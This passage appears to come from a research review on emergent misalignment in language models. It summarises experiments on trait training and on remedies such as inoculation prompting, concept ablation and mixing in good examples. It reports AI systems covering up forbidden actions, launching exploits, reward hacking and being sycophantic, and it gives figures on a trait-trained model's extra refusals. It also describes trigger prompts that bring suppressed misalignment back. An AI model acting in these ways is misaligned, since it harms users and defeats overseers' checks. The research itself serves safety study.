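These experiments examined safety after training that didn't target it, but OpenAI has also tested the effects of deliberately training good behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and a good answer withdraws the claim.

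These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.607 out of 1 and the comparison model scored 0.406.

The researchers then ran both models on 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, health advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

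The trait-trained model scored higher than the comparison model on a set of graduate-level science questions (76.2% versus 71.5%) and on a test of software engineering (30.5% versus 23.4%). It also scored slightly higher on math and following instructions, but chance could explain those differences. Safety and capability improved together, as we would expect if they shared a mechanism. However, the scoring criteria often rewarded careful reasoning as well as honesty, so the model may simply have learned both from the data.

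Two further experiments indicate that the broad improvement came from what the training rewarded, not from the topics of the conversations. When the extra conversations were only about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks was 0.400, compared with 0.136. When the researchers instead kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the original reward had improved seven of them.

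The trait-trained model also refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% versus 13.2% of cases on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday chats. The extra refusals are a drawback, but they don't explain the gains. On questions that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

A single intervention improved most of the alignment evaluations, even though scores on different evaluations were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's existing models. The average rank correlation was 0.107 for models from o3 to GPT-5.5. These models differ in many ways that can hide a common influence, so a weak correlation across them doesn't rule out a strong coupling between the traits being evaluated.

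### How much survived harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues next fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Loss without reinforcement learning | Loss after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
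| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model lost on average 80% as much as the other model on the two health evaluations, but only 28% as much on the three broader ones. It still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the bad behavior spread to other subjects. So a model's earlier training can weaken the coupling behind emergent misalignment.

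It isn't clear that the beneficial traits caused the protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the other model had no reinforcement learning, and a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection. A comparison with the model trained on standard data would be fairer, but they used that model only when testing resistance to prompts. A prompt to give poor medical guidance lowered the standard-data model's average health score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. A prompt to give careful guidance helped both about equally. The trait-trained model had therefore become harder to push toward bad behavior without becoming less responsive to prompts in general.

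### A less optimistic view from Anthropic

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the team's experience, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

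The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the companies used different kinds of training. Anthropic found that training on dilemmas like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. OpenAI rewarded many traits in many settings, which should generalize better than training for one test.

OpenAI's figures also give some support to Lindsey's view. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or other production data. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those 16, but the average gain across them was a modest 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. There may have been less room for improvement on real conversations, but the model may also have learned to behave well mainly in situations that resemble tests. The 3.6-point gain is the more relevant figure for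 deciding how far to trust this kind of training.

### Why a few good answers can undo thousands of bad ones

Bad behavior can also disappear under harmless training. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

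The link between insecure code and general misbehavior may have been weak, so that a small amount of training broke it. Alternatively, a single feature, such as the toxic persona feature, may control the bad behavior and be easy to turn up or down. In that case, the training changed only the feature's level, and the link is as strong as before.

The order of the examples matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 code examples, 1,500 of them secure and the rest insecure, it still became mildly misaligned. But when the secure examples came last, fewer than 150 were enough to reverse the effect of 6,000 insecure ones. If fine-tuning simply added up evidence about the assistant's character, order would make no difference. In the invented villain example, where each reckless answer multiplies the odds of a villain by 50 and each careful answer roughly halves them,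 it would take about 34,000 careful answers to cancel 6,000 reckless ones.

Gradient descent works differently because it corrects errors. Once a model predicts the bad answers well, more of them hardly change it. Suppose a single number s determines the probability p of a bad answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each bad training example raises s by 0.1 × (1 − p), and each good one lowers it by 0.1 × p. The step size of 0.1 is invented, and p starts at 0.1%.

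| Bad examples | Probability of a bad answer afterwards | Good examples needed to bring it down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | about 150 |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | about 175 |

Ten times as much bad training lengthens recovery by only about a sixth. A switch like this reverses quickly even if it completely controls every bad behavior, so quick reversal isn't evidence that the link is weak.

Training on health advice, which has nothing to do with code, removed most of the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This favors a shared mechanism, because separate side effects in many areas would be unlikely to vanish together after training on one unrelated subject. Vetter and colleagues' steering results also support a shared mechanism, since changing single features returned misaligned models almost to normal. A more mundane explanation is that training on any set of good answers restores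 the model's usual style.

A single shared mechanism can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The insecure coding must also have had a separate cause that retraining on health advice did not remove. On a wider set of tests, all of the bad behaviors became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

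Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that some personas are more deeply entrenched than others. A few steps of supervised fine-tuning might bring out a persona only shallowly, while long reinforcement learning makes it durable. This would explain why the misaligned GPT-4o recovered so quickly and why the trait-trained model resisted bad medical advice. However, the experiments used different models and training methods, so the comparison is loose. It is also unclear whether beneficial traits would survive months of ordinary fine-tuning by customers, since Jagadeesh and colleagues tested only harmful fine-tuning.

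Recovery can also be less complete than it looks. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives one example in which harmless training lowered the misalignment score of a model's answer from 95 to 55 out of 100. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on good answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each could make a model look well behaved under ordinary prompts, but when a prompt resembled the bad training data, the model showed the same broad misalignment as one that had received no remedy. The bad behaviors still appear together in such models, so the remedy has only made the link between them depend on context. A developer who tests the model with general questions after applying a remedy could easily miss this.

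## Which kind of link is easier to break?

Some models behave well until a prompt resembles their old training data, so a link between traits can seem broken when it isn't. One measure of how easy a link is to break is therefore whether the unwanted trait later returns. Two others are how much the developer must know beforehand, such as which training examples carry the unwanted trait, and how much of the wanted trait survives. Remedies that do well on one measure often do badly on another.

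### Unbundling the data

When two traits have separate causes, a developer can rewrite the examples to show only the wanted trait, drop a reward that favors the unwanted one (as OpenAI did with the goblins), or retrain without one ingredient.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured how well unbundling works. For each of six pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted, they prepared a mixed answer to every request, which showed both traits, and a clean answer, which showed only the wanted one. In one pair, the assistant introduces itself (wanted) and then agrees too eagerly with the user (unwanted). The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the pairs, with the wanted trait first. The last two rows are for methods described below.

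| Training | Self-introduction / sycophancy | Historical background / dangerous sports advice | Technical terms / harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 28 | 2 / 16 | 49 / 8 |
| 95% mixed answers, 5% clean | 100 / 69 | 84 / 82 | 90 / 90 |
| Clean answers to every request | 100 / 21 | 82 / 27 | 83 / 5 |
| Only the clean 5% | 94 / 22 | 40 / 36 | 34 / 13 |
| Inoculation prompting | 94 / 47 | 77 / 58 | 88 / 77 |
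| Stratified inoculation prompting | 95 / 23 | 83 / 23 | 80 / 17 |

When trained on a clean answer to every request, the models learned the wanted trait almost fully and picked up little or none of the unwanted one. But developers rarely have a clean answer for every request. If they can only filter out the mixed answers, they may lose most of the data. The model trained on the remaining 5% used fewer technical terms than it had before any training. Part of this shortfall came from training for a twentieth as long. Repeating the small clean set to make up the difference helped the models keep the wanted trait, but in some of the six setups it made many answers unusable.

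All of these remedies affect only what a model learns in its next training run, so the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned the bundle. That checkpoint may be very early. Tice and colleagues pretrained a model on text with most discussion of AI removed, and it still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The rest of the text was enough for the model to learn whatever links bad advice to general misbehavior.

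### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting can separate two traits even when every training example shows both. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without the instruction.

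The method can also weaken a shared mechanism. In the earlier villain example, careful advisers gave reckless advice 1% of the time and villains 50%, so each reckless answer multiplied the odds of a villain by 50. Suppose that when someone asks for reckless advice, careful advisers give it 40% of the time and villains still give it 50%. Each reckless answer would then multiply the odds by only 1.25, and after three answers the probability of a villain would be 0.2% instead of 99%. After 31 answers, however, it would reach 50%. The instruction works best if it makes reckless advice equally likely from both characters.

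This fits another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behavior before training, the better it suppresses that behavior afterwards. Error correction could also explain this, because if the instruction alone makes a model misbehave 95% of the time, the bad examples leave little for training to correct. Either way, a developer can compare many instructions with little compute before training. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out harmful advice at all, possibly because the models refused.

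The results of inoculation vary widely. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut broad misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Presenting the code as a legitimate security exercise cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero and raised the share of coherent code from 65% to 87%. But in the table above, ordinary inoculation lowered sycophancy only from 69 to 47 and harmful financial advice only from 90 to 77.

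Sycophancy may be especially resistant. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that suppressing agreement isn't enough, because the model also has to reject the user's false claim and give the right answer. In its tests on math problems, inoculated models rarely did.

Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that when the same instruction accompanies every training example, a model may show the traits it learned, wanted and unwanted, only when that instruction is present. Varying the instruction's wording brought back the wanted trait but also more of the unwanted one. This makes it harder to interpret a result from Wichers and colleagues, cited by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, in which inoculating a model against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy. The two traits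 might share a mechanism, or the model might have learned to show both only when the training prompt is present.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce this problem with stratified inoculation prompting. They put the inoculation prompt only on the mixed examples, pair the clean 5% with many ordinary prompts, and repeat the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training. The model can then learn that the wanted trait should appear without the inoculation prompt. Sycophancy fell to 23, close to the 21 from fully clean data. In the model trained on financial advice, 12.6% of coherent answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 28.5% under ordinary inoculation and 76.0% without inoculation.

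The developer needs to be sure about only a few examples. Deliberately putting mixed examples in the clean set made the unwanted trait show up much more in ordinary answers, while inoculating clean examples by mistake made little difference. So it's safest to inoculate any doubtful example.

### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout training, but not afterwards, so the model has to learn its task without using them. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues, who invented the method, used it to cut the broad misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. The method requires a lot of advance knowledge, since, as Nadaf notes, finding the directions required a model that had already become misaligned.

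Drake and Eberstadt removed a single persona direction and reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model mostly kept its habit of writing insecure code, which made up 8.0% of its coherent code, compared with 10.4% after the random removal. When Nadaf removed persona directions during training, the model lost both its broad misalignment and the reckless financial advice it was meant to learn. The type of task may explain the difference, because a model can write insecure code without portraying a bad character, but giving reckless advice may itself be part of the character.

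How a developer blocks the direction also matters. In Drake and Eberstadt's test on bad medical advice, steering away from it during training roughly doubled misalignment, apparently because the weights adjusted to compensate. Removing the direction completely prevents this, because it also removes whatever the weights add along that direction. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that blocking the persona helps when it is only a shortcut for a distant task, but can do harm when it is part of how the model solves the task.

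Nadaf cites two cases in which milder penalties failed in a different way. In one, a model penalized for using a trait's direction learned the trait through other directions. In the other, a penalty on misaligned features worked at first, but the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

Nadaf also tried to block the mechanism in the weights. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal. Nadaf then identified the directions in which the weights of three misaligned models had changed most consistently, and kept a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights along them. The model's preference for prewritten misaligned answers over good ones fell by 0.54 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.15 when Nadaf blocked random directions. But the share of the model's own answers that were misaligned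 fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

Along with that small gain, the model became much worse at portraying a capable bad character on request. Its score for this ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 when Nadaf blocked random directions instead. We would expect this result if the same component contributes to both the unwanted behavior and a useful ability. However, Nadaf tried only one strength of the constraint, so a weaker one might offer a better tradeoff.

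### Mixing in good examples

A developer can also add examples of good behavior to the training data instead of intervening directly on the model's internals. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The aim was for the model to learn the narrow bad behavior without becoming misaligned in general.

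They first added random good answers, then chose the answers more carefully. For each candidate, they computed

s = (L_mis − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

L_good is the prediction error of a well-behaved model on the answer, L_mis is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low errors from distorting the score. A high score means that a well-behaved model would probably give the answer and a misaligned one would not. The researchers discarded refusals because they made the trained model less coherent.

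The table averages each method's results over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate test in which a smaller model learned math through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was 66% before training and 91% after training without any defense.

| Method | Reduction in broad misalignment | Narrow behavior kept | Math accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing the model's predictions | 92% | 49% | 88% |
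| Steering toward "evil" during training | 97% | 53% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 93% | 91% |
| 5% random good answers | 87% | 99% | 91% |
| 5% selected good answers | 94% | 102% | not tested |

Using selected good answers gave the best balance. Steering toward "evil" reduced broad misalignment slightly more, but it also removed about half of the narrow behavior and ruined the math training. The penalty for changing the model's predictions also had a serious weakness, because it kept a model from learning arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped. Inoculation did poorly in this model but worked much better in one with 32 billion parameters. The misalignment figures come from one run each, so small differences between methods mean little.

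Selecting good answers requires having some misaligned models, but not knowing what is wrong with the new data. For the test on insecure code, Kaczér and colleagues chose the good answers using models trained only on bad medical, legal and security advice. Training only the top layers requires even less advance knowledge, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that it reduces the spread of unsafe advice to new topics.

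Adding good examples probably works because a generally bad character no longer fits all of the training data. The model can reduce its errors only by learning when to behave badly and when not to, which is the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found harder to learn.

### Editing a finished model

Nadaf tried three ways of editing a shared mechanism out of the weights after training, and all of them failed.

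The first edit was meant to remove the tendency to behave badly while keeping the ability to portray bad characters. The ability declined more than the tendency, but the difference could have been due to chance. The second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that had made each of three models misaligned. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reliably reduce misalignment in any of the models.

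In the third, Nadaf edited the weights so that they could no longer write along the persona directions, then injected those directions into the edited model. Bringing back the misalignment took the same injection strength as in the unedited model, though it should have taken more if the edit had removed the mechanism. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

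All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, so their failures are not fully independent. Nadaf has not tried editing, after training, the weight directions used in the training constraint, so a better edit may exist.

Steering a finished model while it runs can work better, as Vetter and colleagues showed by repairing models with single features. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that caused the most misalignment when strengthened often failed to repair misaligned models. The developer must find the right feature for each case and keep steering for as long as people use the model.

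### When the behavior comes back

Many of these success rates come from ordinary test questions. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for each answer to be formatted as a Python string, 25.0% were. The results for mixing in good examples may therefore miss similar misalignment, since Kaczér and colleagues used general questions to measure broad misalignment.

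Training on good examples afterwards left much less misalignment. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. A developer may therefore be able to undo much of a learned link with enough further training, although this test covered only eight questions.

Suppressed behavior is particularly prone to return after inoculation, which teaches a model to behave badly when a certain instruction is present. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought back the behavior they had suppressed. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 learned to identify as Hitler from biographical answers, and the inoculation prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Nine of ten training runs suppressed the persona when there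 was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt brought it back in nearly 100% of answers, compared with 31% in models trained without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back in a substantial share of answers.

Whether a prompt brings back suppressed behavior seems to depend more on how closely it resembles the training prompt than on what it asks for. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that prompts resembling those used in training raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51, and that prompts negating the original instruction often still brought out bad behavior. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that bring back the most suppressed behavior produce activations closest to those of the training prompt. Developers could use this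 similarity to choose which prompts to test.

The effect also qualifies the result of the best-known control for emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 looked well behaved after training on insecure code for a security course, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were framed as preparation for a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

Training a model on its own answers can reduce the risk. When GPT-4.1 was trained this way, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. This result is relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and where Anthropic has used inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct fix, in which the model is trained to answer as it would without the inoculation prompt, even when the prompt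 is present.

### Does linkage break while pleiotropy persists?

Genetics suggests that links from co-occurrence should be easy to break and links from a shared mechanism hard to break. The experiments partly support this. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used clean data to separate traits with almost no drawbacks, while Nadaf's constraint on a shared mechanism damaged a useful ability and barely reduced the unwanted behavior.

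But timing matters more in networks than in breeding. A breeder can separate linked genes many generations after they came together, because the genes remain distinct. Once a network has merged two habits that occurred together into one mechanism, training it on examples of one habit without the other can still strengthen both. Co-occurrence is the easier link to break only if the developer catches it before the habits merge.

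Model trainers also have remedies that breeders lack. Recombination can't separate two genes that are always inherited together, but an added instruction separated Spanish from capital letters even though every training example had both. A shared mechanism is also easier to avoid than a pleiotropic gene, because a model can often learn the same behavior in another way. By adding 5% well-chosen good answers to the training data, Kaczér and colleagues prevented most of the broad misalignment and kept the narrow behavior, at least on ordinary questions. The wild radishes had some of this flexibility too, since selection separated two strongly correlated traits within nine generations.

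The most awkward difference from genetics is that a link between traits in a network can be broken in one context and intact in another. Once recombination has separated two linked genes, a change in environment won't rejoin them. But asking a language model to format its answer as a Python string can be enough to restore a link that is broken in other contexts.
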